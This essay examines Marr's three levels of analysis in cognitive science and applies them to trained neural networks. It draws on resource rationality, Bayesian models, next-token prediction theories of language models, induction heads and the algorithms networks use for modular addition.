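A computation can be possible but not worth the effort. Suppose you win £10 for picking the better of two options, and you can recall past cases to help you choose. Each case has a 70% chance of favouring the better option, so you will be right 70% of the time if you go by a single case and about 84% of the time if you go by the majority of five.

If the time you spend thinking of each case is worth 10p, one case is worth £7.00 − £0.10 = £6.90 on average and five are worth £8.37 − £0.50 = £7.87. If the time is worth 50p per case, one case is worth £6.50 and five are worth £5.87. The best policy therefore depends on the value of the time each case takes, which you can't find out by studying the two options.

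Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) build on this idea, which later became known as resource-rational analysis. They look for the best use of limited computing resources, and see this as a way to connect the computational and algorithmic levels. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, claim that such models can reconcile the mind's most impressive skills with its apparent irrationality. In anchoring, for example, people's estimates stay too close to a number they started from. It may be sensible to stop adjusting once the gain in accuracy no longer justifies the extra computation, even though the result looks like a mistake.

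Griffiths and colleagues recommend considering resource limits "somewhat independently" of the computational-level model. They first define the ideal solution and then look for the best way to approximate it. Pillow overstates their position by citing them as evidence against separating the levels.

Love thinks this doesn't connect the levels. An approximation isn't an algorithm for the function it approximates, just as a sorting algorithm that leaves the list out of order is not really a sorting algorithm. It may even match some other function better. He also thinks that adding the limits to the computational theory can't fix this, because assumptions about processing resources don't belong there.

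Whether processing limits belong in the computational theory depends on the task. If the task is to choose well before the opportunity passes, what is lost by delaying is part of the problem. The speed of neurons is not part of the problem, but it determines how much delay each step of thinking causes. A theorist could therefore describe the general trade-off without studying brains, but would need measurements to work out which policy is best for a person.

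*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) argues that resource rationality moves intractability to evolution rather than removing it. If evolution gave us a good policy for using limited resources, we still have to explain how evolution found that policy among all the alternatives.

### Computing with physical quantities

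Marr's cash register can use the same numerals and the same rule for carrying whether it contains gears or transistors. It is harder to separate the algorithm from the physical process in an analogue computer, because it represents one quantity by another. To add 37 and 25, you could pour 37 millilitres of water into a jug that already holds 25, and read off 62. This method uses no digits or carrying, and "pour one into the other" describes both the algorithm and the physical process.

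As Pillow reports, the philosopher Corey Maley argued in 2021 that the algorithm and its implementation are a single level in analogue computation, which would leave only two levels for neural systems. The liquid can even affect what the jug computes. Pouring 50 millilitres of pure alcohol into 50 of water gives about 96, because the molecules pack together more closely, so you have to know some chemistry to know whether the jug adds.

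But we can still describe analogue devices without mentioning their materials. Water flowing into a tank and charge flowing into a capacitor both accumulate over time, so an engineer could use either to integrate a signal. The brainstem also integrates a signal to hold the eyes still. The tank and the capacitor share a procedure, "accumulate the flow". Maley's argument therefore shows that the algorithm and the implementation can be very close, but not that distinguishing them is always pointless. It also doesn't affect the computational level, because describing how a tank or a capacitor works doesn't explain why eyes need an integrator.

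Neural networks raise a similar problem. Pillow quotes the neuroscientist Tony Movshon as saying that Marr's separation of the levels is "anathema" to a connectionist, who thinks the connections are the computation. Pillow adds that one could assign recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, to any of the three levels.

### Sketches of mechanisms

Some philosophers deny that a computational description can explain anything by itself. Piccinini and Carl Craver call such descriptions "elliptical or incomplete mechanistic explanations", sketches that researchers have yet to fill in with parts and activities. Craver and David Kaplan similarly require the variables in an explanatory model to correspond to features of the mechanism.

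This requirement excludes models that predict a result without capturing what produces it. *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience* (van Bree, 2023) gives the example of a speedometer. You can predict a car's speed accurately from the needle, but the needle does nothing to make the car move. In van Bree's own view, the algorithm and the physical parts together explain the computation.

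Bechtel and Shagrir reply that part of the explanation is outside the mechanism. A complete account of the cells that detect edges would still leave out the link between changes in brightness and the boundaries of objects. How often brightness changes at the edge of a stone is a fact about the world that makes the mechanism useful, not a feature of any mechanism in the animal. This is true even if, as a mechanist could say, the brain belongs to a larger mechanism, as the eye-movement network belongs to one that includes the eye.

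They also defend the algorithmic level, using an example from molecular biology. Suppose X and Y suppress each other. Whichever is stronger keeps the other suppressed, so the pair can act as a switch. In models of this arrangement, it can take a strong signal to turn the switch on, and the switch then stays on until the signal falls much lower. This is useful for a cell that has to finish one step before it goes back to an earlier one. The switch works this way over a wide range of conditions, whatever X and Y are made of, so a biologist who recognises the pattern can understand it without simulating every molecule.

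The mechanists are right that a mathematical function alone doesn't explain how a brain does anything. Their criticism is weaker against Marr's question of why the function is appropriate, because more detail about the mechanism wouldn't answer it. In this sense the computational level explains something on its own, though researchers still have to study the mechanism to be sure that it computes the function.

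### Bayesian models and their critics

If theorists don't have to say anything about mechanisms, they might be free to make up whatever theory fits. This concern has come up most often about Bayesian models of the mind, which treat thinking and perception as reasoning under uncertainty. According to Bayes's rule, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing some evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand, called the prior, multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Bayesians often describe their models as computational theories in Marr's sense and take no position on how the brain carries them out.

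A picture of a disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could show a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. If bumps and dents are equally common and light comes from above 90% of the time, Bayes's rule gives a 90% probability that the disc is a bump. If volunteers answer "bump" only 75% of the time, a modeller who assumes that people's answers follow the probabilities can fit the result perfectly by lowering the prior for light from above to 75%, and could fit any other result just as well by changing the prior.

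In *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, Mangalam (2025) traces this complaint to earlier critics. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis warned that many Bayesian models are too flexible for any result to refute them, and that researchers often adjust them after seeing the data. Matt Jones and Bradley Love argued that the models are poorly constrained and often neglect mechanisms. Mangalam goes further and accuses supporters of treating Bayesian inference as a metaphor when critics ask for a mechanism, and as a mechanism when critics complain that the metaphor is loose.

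Much of his paper is about claims that neurons carry out Bayesian inference, and about the free energy principle, which aims to derive perception, action and learning from a single mathematical quantity. A Bayesian analysis of the shaded disc could be correct even if all those claims were false. The problem of the adjustable prior is more general, but modellers can solve it by estimating the prior separately. They could measure where light comes from in the places people live, or fit the prior to people's answers about discs and then use it to predict their answers about other shapes.

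The psychologist Michael Frank defends the models differently in *Marr's attacks and more* (2015). He thinks critics confuse computational analysis with the assumption that people reason optimally. A theorist can calculate how well an ideal observer would do with the available information, compare this with what people do, and reject the model's assumptions if the two don't match.

Bechtel and Shagrir think Marr's theories describe the function a system computes, though in idealised form, whereas Bayesian models describe the function it should compute and assume that the brain approximates it. That assumption makes a Bayesian theory harder to refute, since its supporters can blame any mismatch on the approximation. The assumption is also hard to avoid, because full Bayesian calculations become intractable for problems of realistic size.

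Frank's own research shows one way to test such excuses. People had failed to learn certain patterns in artificial languages, and he wondered whether they had forgotten the examples. He let them listen to the sentences as often as they liked, or gave them the sentences on index cards. People then did almost perfectly on some problems, so memory had been the obstacle there. Many people still found other problems difficult, even with all the sentences in front of them. Frank could tell these cases apart only because he moved back and forth between studying the task and studying the limits of the people doing it.

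Jones and Love also thought Bayesians paid too little attention to the environment, but Nick Chater and his colleagues replied that Bayesian models often include explicit assumptions about it. Chater's group recommends starting with the function, as Marr did. Their example is a pocket calculator with unfamiliar symbols, whose algorithms we are much more likely to understand if we first realise that it adds. Bechtel and Shagrir agree, but ask how we would find out that it adds, since the environment doesn't always make this obvious.

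### Proposed repairs

Poggio thought in 2012 that it was time to emphasise the connections between the levels again. He also wanted to add evolution at the top of the list, above learning. He doubted that better learning algorithms could fully explain how people learn so much from so few examples. People must also start with a great deal of built-in knowledge, produced by evolution. If we knew how to evolve a machine that learns, we could obtain one without understanding its learning algorithm.

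Joel Leibo, whose comments Poggio printed at the end of the paper, asked whether evolution isn't just one kind of learning algorithm. He also doubted that anyone could describe a system completely at the level of learning or evolution, as one is supposed to be able to at each of Marr's levels. This doubt seems right, because an account of how a visual system came to compute something, though important, is a history rather than another description of the same computation. Poggio admits that any complete list of levels is arbitrary. His more useful proposal, which doesn't require any new levels, is that a theory of vision should make predictions at several levels so that experiments can test it at each.

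Love's research shows how one can start at the middle level, the algorithm. People might decide whether an animal is a bird by comparing it with an average bird, called a prototype, or with all the individual birds they remember, called exemplars. In one task, both models fitted people's choices equally well. Love and his colleagues then compared the models with brain scans and found that changes in brain activity matched the internal states of the exemplar model more closely.

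Van Bree calls this a middle-out approach, because the algorithm constrains theories of both the computation and the brain. Circuit data and other brain measurements have a clear use in this approach, but they don't have to supply the theory. As Love says, one could look at brain scans all day without coming up with the idea of a prototype. Somebody has to propose the candidates first, but the candidates can be algorithms rather than computational theories.

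Frank compares the levels with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "stances", ways of looking at a system that one can adopt when they help. He finds it odd to criticise researchers for the level they work on, and thinks it more useful to point out something their theory doesn't explain. On this view, Marr's order is one option among several. But a researcher who chooses one level still can't ignore evidence from the others. If a theory of belief would take a brain 36,500 years to carry out, it is false of people, whichever level the researcher prefers.

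## What the levels are in a trained neural network

Researchers can read every number in an artificial neural network, which nobody can do for a brain. The network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from other units by weights, which set the strength of each connection, then adds up the products and passes on a result. The weights usually start random. To train the network, engineers choose an objective, typically a penalty for wrong outputs, and a computer repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce it. A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 20%, the penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. At 50%, it would be about 0.7. To write a reply, the trained model chooses a token using its probabilities,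 adds it to the text and repeats.

### The learning process and the finished network

One can ask Marr's three questions about training or about the network it produces. These are different systems. Training turns a collection of text into a set of weights, while a trained language model turns a prompt into probabilities for the next token.

In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) mainly examine the learning process. One of their examples is DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from the picture on the screen. At the computational level, its goal is to choose the actions that earn the most reward. The algorithm is Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring and corrects the estimate during play. For example, if the system estimated that a move would bring 10 points, then received 2 and now estimates 9 more, it raises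 its original estimate towards 11. The neural network that stores these estimates belongs to the implementational level, along with the rest of the software.

But Hamrick and Mohamed also analyse the visual part of this network separately, which moves it up a level. Its goal is then to describe a scene compactly, in a way that doesn't depend on where things are in the picture. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere, is one algorithm for this, and the choice of computer chip belongs to the implementation.

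They use the levels to clarify the complaint that DQN doesn't really know what a paddle or a ball is. This could mean that the designers set the wrong goal by rewarding points instead of the discovery of objects, in which case DQN needs a new objective. Or it could mean that this kind of network is bad at representing separate objects, in which case DQN needs a different kind of network.

Neither analysis shows whether a trained player keeps track of the ball. Finding out requires studying the finished network. Its computational level is the function it came to compute, and its algorithm is the procedure that training produced. The designer of a cash register chooses an algorithm and then builds it, but nobody chose the trained network's algorithm, so researchers have to discover it.

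### Why the weights give only a trivial answer

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that we understand the hardware language models run on very well, unlike the brain, but that their billions of automatically adjusted weights make the procedure behind a decision hard to understand.

One could answer Marr's question about the algorithm by listing every calculation. The network converts each token of "The capital of France is" into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. It multiplies these numbers by its weights, combines the results, and repeats this through many layers until it has a probability for every possible next token. This sequence of calculations is called the forward pass. This description is complete, and anyone with enough time could follow it by hand and get the same probabilities.

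Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, call this application of Marr's levels trivial. Calling the embeddings the representation and the forward pass the algorithm leaves out what the embeddings represent and what the calculations achieve. Specifying a representation in Marr's sense requires saying what information it makes explicit, and a reader can't tell from a printout of 4,000 numbers whether they contain the information that France is a country. The function can also be described trivially, as the complete table of prompts and probabilities.

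Davies and Khakzar therefore separate semantic interpretation, which identifies the properties of the input that the network represents, from algorithmic interpretation, which identifies what the network does with them. A common tool for semantic interpretation is a probe, a small classifier used to predict a property from the embeddings. Given the embeddings for "the cat meows", a probe might label "cat" as a noun and "meows" as a verb.

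A successful probe shows that the embeddings contain the information, but not that the network uses it. A powerful probe may have learned to do the task itself. A more direct test of whether the network uses the information is to change the embeddings and check whether the output changes as expected. If it does, the information matters, but researchers still have to find out which steps lead from it to the answer.

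### Next-token prediction as a theory of the task

Researchers do know the objective of the training, and some propose it as the computational theory of a language model. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, make the best case for this. ("Autoregression" here means predicting each token from the ones before it.) They made three predictions from the fact that language models learn to predict Internet text:

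1. Models do better on tasks that are common in the text than on equally complex tasks that are rare.
2. They do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has only one correct answer.
3. They sometimes do better when the input is likely, but this matters less than the likelihood of the answer.

The second prediction is the most surprising. The rot-13 cipher, for example, replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. Someone who knows this rule should be able to decode a message equally well whether or not it is an ordinary sentence.

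McCoy and colleagues use Bayes's rule to explain why the probability of an answer might affect how a language model decodes a message. The best output is the one with the highest P(input | output) × P(output). The first factor measures how well the coded message fits a proposed answer, and the second measures how common that answer is as text. Suppose the hidden word is "jungle", but "bridge" is 20 times as likely in that sentence. A model that has learned the cipher perfectly gives "bridge" a fit of zero, so it doesn't matter how common the word is. If the model has learned the cipher imperfectly, it might give "jungle" a fit of 0.6 and "bridge" 0.05. Multiplying each fit by the word's relative likelihood gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for "jungle" and 0.05 × 20 = 1 for "bridge", so the model wrongly outputs "bridge".

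They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. Their likely sentences came from a news service. They made less likely ones by substituting unexpected words of the same length, and the least likely by also shuffling the words. Some of GPT-4's results, including a counting result that Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, also report, were:

| What varied | Task | Accuracy in the likelier case | Accuracy in the less likely case |
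|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Translate into a common or rare form of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Answer | Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Answer | Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Answer | Count letters, when there are 30 or 29 | 97% | 17% |
| Input | Encode a sentence in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |

The counting result is especially informative because 29 letters are no harder to count than 30, but people write the number 30 more often. In one example, GPT-4 answered "30" when there were 29 letters.

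McCoy and colleagues describe the problem GPT-4 has to solve, and say that this is an analysis at Marr's computational level. They don't claim that GPT-4 actually multiplies these two probabilities. But the prediction about likely answers also depends on the model's imperfections, since a perfect next-token predictor would decode unlikely messages as well as likely ones. They therefore tested a theory of the task combined with an assumption about how well the network has learned it.

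The effect was weaker, but still present, in a model with additional training in reasoning. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview, which works through a problem in a hidden chain of thought before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It did much better than earlier models on rare tasks. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy, and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. But it used far more reasoning tokens for the rarer version, so tasks can differ in difficulty even when the model's accuracy on them is similar.

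*Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that instructions written by a language model improved cipher decoding most for the less common shifts, possibly because the instructions explain what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. The models it names, including Llama 3.1 and o3-mini, date from 2024 and early 2025. Today's leading models are much more capable, so these error rates should not be assumed to apply to them. McCoy and colleagues predicted only which problems would be harder, not that models would always fail at them.

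### What the objective leaves open

If a model could reach the lowest possible penalty, the objective would determine its outputs. Suppose that "The capital of France is" continues with "Paris" 80% of the time in the training text and with "a" the other 20%. The average penalty is lowest, at 0.50, when the model gives "Paris" a probability of 80%. It rises to 0.54 at 90% and to 0.69 at 50%.

But this applies only to prompts from the same source as the training text, and to a model that has learned perfectly. More than one function can fit the objective and still differ on unfamiliar inputs. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) give an example from vision. Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested image-recognition networks on unnatural pictures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and found that the networks relied more on texture than on shape. In ordinary photographs, cats have both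 a cat's shape and a cat's fur, so a network can get a low penalty by using either. Researchers can tell which one it uses only by testing it on unnatural pictures or by looking inside it.

The objective also doesn't specify how to carry out the task. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) suggests treating each chess move as a token and a game as a sentence. A model that predicts moves in games between strong players then has the same objective as one that predicts recipes, but only the first has to learn something about chess. "Predict the next token" therefore has the same weakness Marr saw in "take the opponent's king".

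For this reason, He and colleagues think it makes sense to divide a large model's behaviour into separate abilities, even though its builders specified the objective. They compare this with evolution, whose only "objective" is more offspring, though biologists still study how an animal finds food or recognises its relatives.

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) puts one such ability, factual recall, at the computational level. It defines a fact as a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris). The task is to supply the attribute given the subject and relation. This description is much more specific than "predict the next token", and it can be wrong about a model. For example, a model might output "Paris" after any mention of France, without using the word "capital". Prompting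 it for France's currency would reveal this, because it would still output "Paris".

Later training creates another problem because it changes the objective. After learning to predict text, most chatbots go through further training to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. Some also learn by reinforcement, which rewards them for solving problems. If a model earns a reward only for answering "Paris", it does best by giving "Paris" a probability of 100%, even if Internet text continues that way only 80% of the time. Its probabilities are then no longer just predictions of what a writer would say.

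In 2023 McCoy and colleagues analysed only next-token prediction, because this phase of training is much longer than the others and, they conjectured, does more to shape a model's basic nature. After testing o1, they concluded that a complete analysis has to include every kind of optimisation applied to a system. This is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a theorist can attribute success on a rare task to the training in reasoning and failure to next-token prediction. To avoid this, the theorist would have to predict how the two kinds of training combine before seeing the results.

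The earlier training can still show in some behaviours but not others. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 had to match the names Julia and Ben with words. It often matched Julia with "home" and "wedding", and Ben with "office" and "salary". But when researchers asked it directly whether women are bad managers, it cautiously advised against stereotypes.

### In-context learning at two levels

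Language models can also learn a pattern from the prompt without a change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning and have explained it at more than one of Marr's levels.

Suppose a prompt reads "2 → 4, 3 →". The rule could be doubling or squaring, since both turn 2 into 4. If doubling is four times as common in such texts, an ideal predictor should give 6 a probability of 80% and 9 a probability of 20%. If the prompt continues "3 → 9, 4 →", only squaring fits, and the answer should be 16. This is Bayesian inference, with each rule's frequency as its prior. He and colleagues describe a proposal of this kind by Sang Michael Xie and colleagues, in which the examples help the model locate a concept it acquired during training.

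A mechanistic explanation starts with attention, the part of a language model that moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer has several attention heads, which can look for different things. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues linked in-context learning to what they called induction heads. These continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If an article mentions "New Haven" and later reaches the word "New" again, the process has two steps:

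1. A head in an earlier layer has added to each token a record of the one before it, so "Haven" carries the information that it followed "New".
2. At the second "New", the induction head looks for a token that followed "New", finds "Haven", and raises its score as the next token.

The Bayesian description explains why this is useful. In general, "York" may be nine times as likely as "Haven" after "New". But an article that has already mentioned New Haven will probably do so again. If the earlier mention favours "Haven" by a factor of 30, the odds become 30 to 9 for "Haven".

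In a simplified network, the two descriptions agree exactly. Language models convert scores into probabilities so that adding b to a token's score multiplies its odds by eᵇ. An induction head that adds 3.4 to the score of "Haven" therefore multiplies its odds by about 30, as Bayes's rule requires. A head that added 1 would multiply them by only 2.7, giving the evidence too little weight. Someone who knew only the mechanism could measure the increase but couldn't judge whether it was the right size.

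Copying by induction heads doesn't explain all in-context learning. It can't produce 16 in the squaring example, because 16 isn't in the prompt. The Bayesian account covers both cases, but it is equally compatible with many other mechanisms, so a good fit to the model's answers wouldn't show which one the model uses.

### How researchers assign their methods to the levels

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside trained networks. Three groups have recently sorted its methods by Marr's levels, and their lists broadly agree but differ on several important methods. One of these is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe a layer's activity as a mixture of a few "features" from a large set. Researchers hope each feature has a single meaning, which individual units often don't.

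| | He and colleagues | Vilas and colleagues | Ku and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What defines the top level | Goals and behaviour | A specific ability | The training objective and ideal solutions |
| Behavioural experiments | Computational | Computational | Mainly algorithmic |
| Sparse autoencoders | Algorithmic | Not assigned by name | Implementational |
| Induction heads | Implementational | Primitives | Implementational |
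| Automated searches for circuits | Implementational | Implementational | Implementational |

Vilas and colleagues follow Marr and Poggio's 1976 scheme, which has an extra level between algorithms and implementation. This level contains primitives, basic operations from which a network can build many algorithms. In their example, the algorithm for factual recall finds the capital of France by raising the scores of words linked to France and of words linked to capitals, then adding the scores together. "Baguette" might get 3 points from France, "Rome" 2 from capital, and "Paris" 3 + 2 = 5, so "Paris" scores highest. The primitive is a kind of memory that detects a pattern, such as "France", and returns the words that go with it. The implementation level concerns which layers contain this memory.

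Some of the disagreement is about the purpose of behavioural experiments. Ku and colleagues use them to infer how a system performs a task, whereas He and colleagues use them mainly to find out what it can do. One experiment can do both. For example, models that handle both text and images become less accurate at finding an object defined by two features, such as a red square among red circles and blue squares, as the number of other objects grows. People show a similar pattern, which suggests that the models process many objects at once and mix up their features.

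Researchers can similarly use sparse autoencoders to study two of Marr's levels. A researcher who reports a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is making a claim about representation. If she then changes the network's activity to strengthen the feature and observes the effect, she is also testing how the network implements it. Because Marr's levels are questions, a single method can address more than one.

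Researchers disagree more deeply about what counts as implementation. Ku and colleagues put artificial units and their weights at this level, as the counterpart of neurons. But a unit is a number in a computer program, and the same network can run on different chips. When Hamrick and Mohamed analyse a convolutional network on its own, they treat the network as the algorithm and the chip as the implementation. They are right by Marr's original definition, which refers to physical parts. But someone who wants to know how a model retrieves the fact that Paris is the capital of France will learn little from the chip, so it is more useful to treat the units as the lowest level of interest.

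The same problem arises with recurrent networks, which neuroscientists often train as models of the brain. Some researchers place these networks at the computational level, but Pillow thinks Marr, who objected to treating programs as theories, would have disagreed. Pillow takes the difficulty of placing them as a sign that the levels don't classify research well.

Suppose researchers train a recurrent network to hold a simulated eye still, as the brainstem does. Before building the network, they have to specify that it should add up velocity to get position, which is a claim about the computation. If they find after training that its activity settles into a row of stable states, one for each eye position, they have learned something about its algorithm. A claim that its units correspond to particular neurons is about implementation, and they need recordings or anatomy to test it.

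Pillow prefers to distinguish descriptive models, which capture patterns in data, from normative ones, which are built to do a task as well as possible. This distinction sorts recurrent networks more cleanly, because one can check whether researchers trained a network to reproduce recordings or to hold the eye still. But it doesn't replace Marr's questions, because a network trained either way can match the recordings while nobody knows how it works.

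## One function, several algorithms: arithmetic in neural networks

Addition is a good test of how much a theory of the task leaves open, because nobody disputes what addition is. When a neural network learns to add, researchers know the function in advance, but unlike the designer of Marr's cash register, they don't know the method. They have found several methods, and networks that get every sum right can use different ones.

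### Addition on a circle

In modular addition, numbers wrap round when they reach a limit called the modulus. Hours on a clock have a modulus of 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add with a modulus of 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers.

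The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on unseen pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the trained network adds.

The method treats numbers as positions on a circle. On a clock face, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The network represents each position by its cosine and sine. To add 9 and 5, it would take three steps:

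1. Look up the coordinates. The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5.
2. Combine them with the school formulas for the sum of two angles. The new cosine is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the new sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the coordinates of 60 degrees, the position of 2.
3. Give each possible answer a score equal to the cosine of the angle between it and this position. The score is 1 for 2, 0.87 for 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, which is on the opposite side.

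In symbols, the score of an answer c is cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle between consecutive numbers.

With 113 numbers on the circle, consecutive numbers would be only about 3 degrees apart, so the right answer would score 1 and the next number 0.998. The network widens this gap by adding up the scores from five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number scores about −2.

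A network could give the same answers as a formula without using it, so Nanda and colleagues tested the formula in several ways. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies, each corresponding to a different circle, were prominent in the network's representation of its inputs, and later parts of the network used five of these. The formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with simple wave functions, which raised its error by only 3% and didn't affect its accuracy.

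The most convincing test was to remove frequencies from the scores. Removing any of the five made the error much larger, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. If the account had left out something important, the second removal should have increased the error.

### A second algorithm with the same answers

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks with a modulus of 59 and found a second method. They call the first method the Clock and the second the Pizza.

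The Clock has to multiply the coordinates of the two numbers, which a transformer can do with its attention mechanism. The Pizza averages them instead. For 9 and 5, the point halfway between (0, −1) and (−0.87, 0.5) is (−0.43, −0.25). All pairs that add up to 2 on the clock, such as 1 and 1, 12 and 2, or 9 and 5, have their midpoints on one line through the centre. The midpoints of pairs that add up to 3 are on another line, 15 degrees away. The network only has to identify which line the midpoint is closest to, and so which slice of the pizza it is in. Each answer has two slices, on opposite sides of the centre. The network can treat them alike by taking absolute values, so it doesn't need to multiply.

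This method fails when two numbers are directly opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. On the clock, 9 + 3 and 10 + 4 have the same midpoint, although the answers are 12 and 2. More generally, the Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which shrinks as the two numbers get further apart. For 9 and 5, which are 120 degrees apart, this factor is ½, so the right answer's lead over its neighbours is half as large as in the Clock.

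With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, because numbers nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another.

They used this weakness to tell the two methods apart. Their measure, distance irrelevance, divides how much the right answer's score varies among pairs that are the same distance apart by how much it varies among all pairs. If the score depends only on distance, the result is 0. The measure was 0.17 for their Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network.

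A second measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how small changes to each number's representation affect the output. In an average, both numbers have the same effect, but in a product, the effect of each depends on the other. The Pizza network scored 99.37% and the Clock network 33.36%.

How well a formula fits the scores is less informative. With a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, but the Clock formula still accounted for 75%. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) describes a similar problem with artificial data, in which waves of the type used in either method can account for 81% of the variation in scores from the other. A fairly high figure is therefore hard to interpret until someone has tried the rival formula.

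Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the attention the networks could learn to see what determines the method. Networks with little learned attention mostly became Pizzas and those with a lot mostly became Clocks, though wider networks needed more attention to become Clocks. All of them reached 100% accuracy on sums outside the training set. But only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy represented numbers on clear circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the details of those methods for later research.

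### One algorithm or two?

Clock and Pizza may be versions of the same algorithm, according to McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*. The algorithm they propose resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. To add 9 + 5 on the clock again, you can use the fact that 12 is 3 × 4 and separately work out the remainders the answer leaves when divided by 3 and by 4. Both are 2. On the clock, 2, 5, 8 and 11 leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and 2, 6 and 10 do so when divided by 4, so the answer is 2, the only number in both lists.

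This doesn't work for 59 or 113, because they are prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version, in which a neighbourhood on a circle replaces each list. Some neurons respond when the answer is in a particular part of one circle, and others when it is in a particular part of another. Because the numbers are in a different order on each circle, neighbourhoods on different circles have only a few answers in common, and with enough circles only one answer is left. They found this pattern in several types of network with between one and four layers. Their theory also implies that the number of circles need only grow with the logarithm of the modulus, which roughly matched their results for moduli of very different sizes.

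They describe their abstract algorithm as a template that leaves room for different "low-level implementations", including the Clock and the Pizza. The template belongs at Marr's algorithmic level, because it describes steps on the way to the answer. A computational theory would cover only what the network computes, which is addition with a modulus of 59, and why that is the right thing to compute. A network that had memorised all 3,481 answers would compute the same function without using any neighbourhoods. The Clock and the Pizza are more detailed algorithms for carrying out the template's steps. They aren't implementations in Marr's sense, because they don't specify anything physical. This fits McClamrock's suggestion that a system can have several algorithmic levels, one inside another.

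Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make the stronger claim that the Clock doesn't occur naturally. They trained hundreds of networks and examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both, they looked at the signals entering the neurons for one frequency. These signals formed a flat disc, as the Pizza's midpoints do, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of their variation. They would have formed a circle if the network had already added the angles, as the Clock requires.

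This is good evidence that both networks start the same way. But networks can share a first step and still produce different outputs, and Zhong and colleagues' Clock and Pizza networks differed greatly in how much the right answer's score depended on distance. Whether they use one algorithm or two therefore depends partly on how much detail an algorithm should include, which Marr never specified.

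### Addition in language models

A language model learns arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text, so we have less reason to expect a tidy method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. They gave the models prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem. A component mattered if this changed the probability of the right answer.

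In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the important components accounted for 96% of performance on problems the model got right, averaged over the four basic operations. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for each operation.

Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. For example, one raised the scores of answers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction was in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the scores of answers between 140 and 160, and a third raises the scores of answers ending in 8. For 226 − 68, the right answer, 158, then gets all three boosts, while every other number gets at most two.

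Nikankin and colleagues call each such rule a heuristic. They matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one heuristic. However, they counted a match even when the problems that activated a neuron and those that fitted the rule overlapped by just over 60%. They concluded that the models add with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers. If so, Marr's division between Type 1 and Type 2 theories applies separately to the task and to the system that performs it. Addition has a clean theory, but the shortest description of how these models add may be a list of rules.

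Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a more orderly account of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the models represent numbers on a helix. As the numbers increase, their representations move steadily in one direction while going round circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. In this account, the models add by combining two helices in a version of the Clock.

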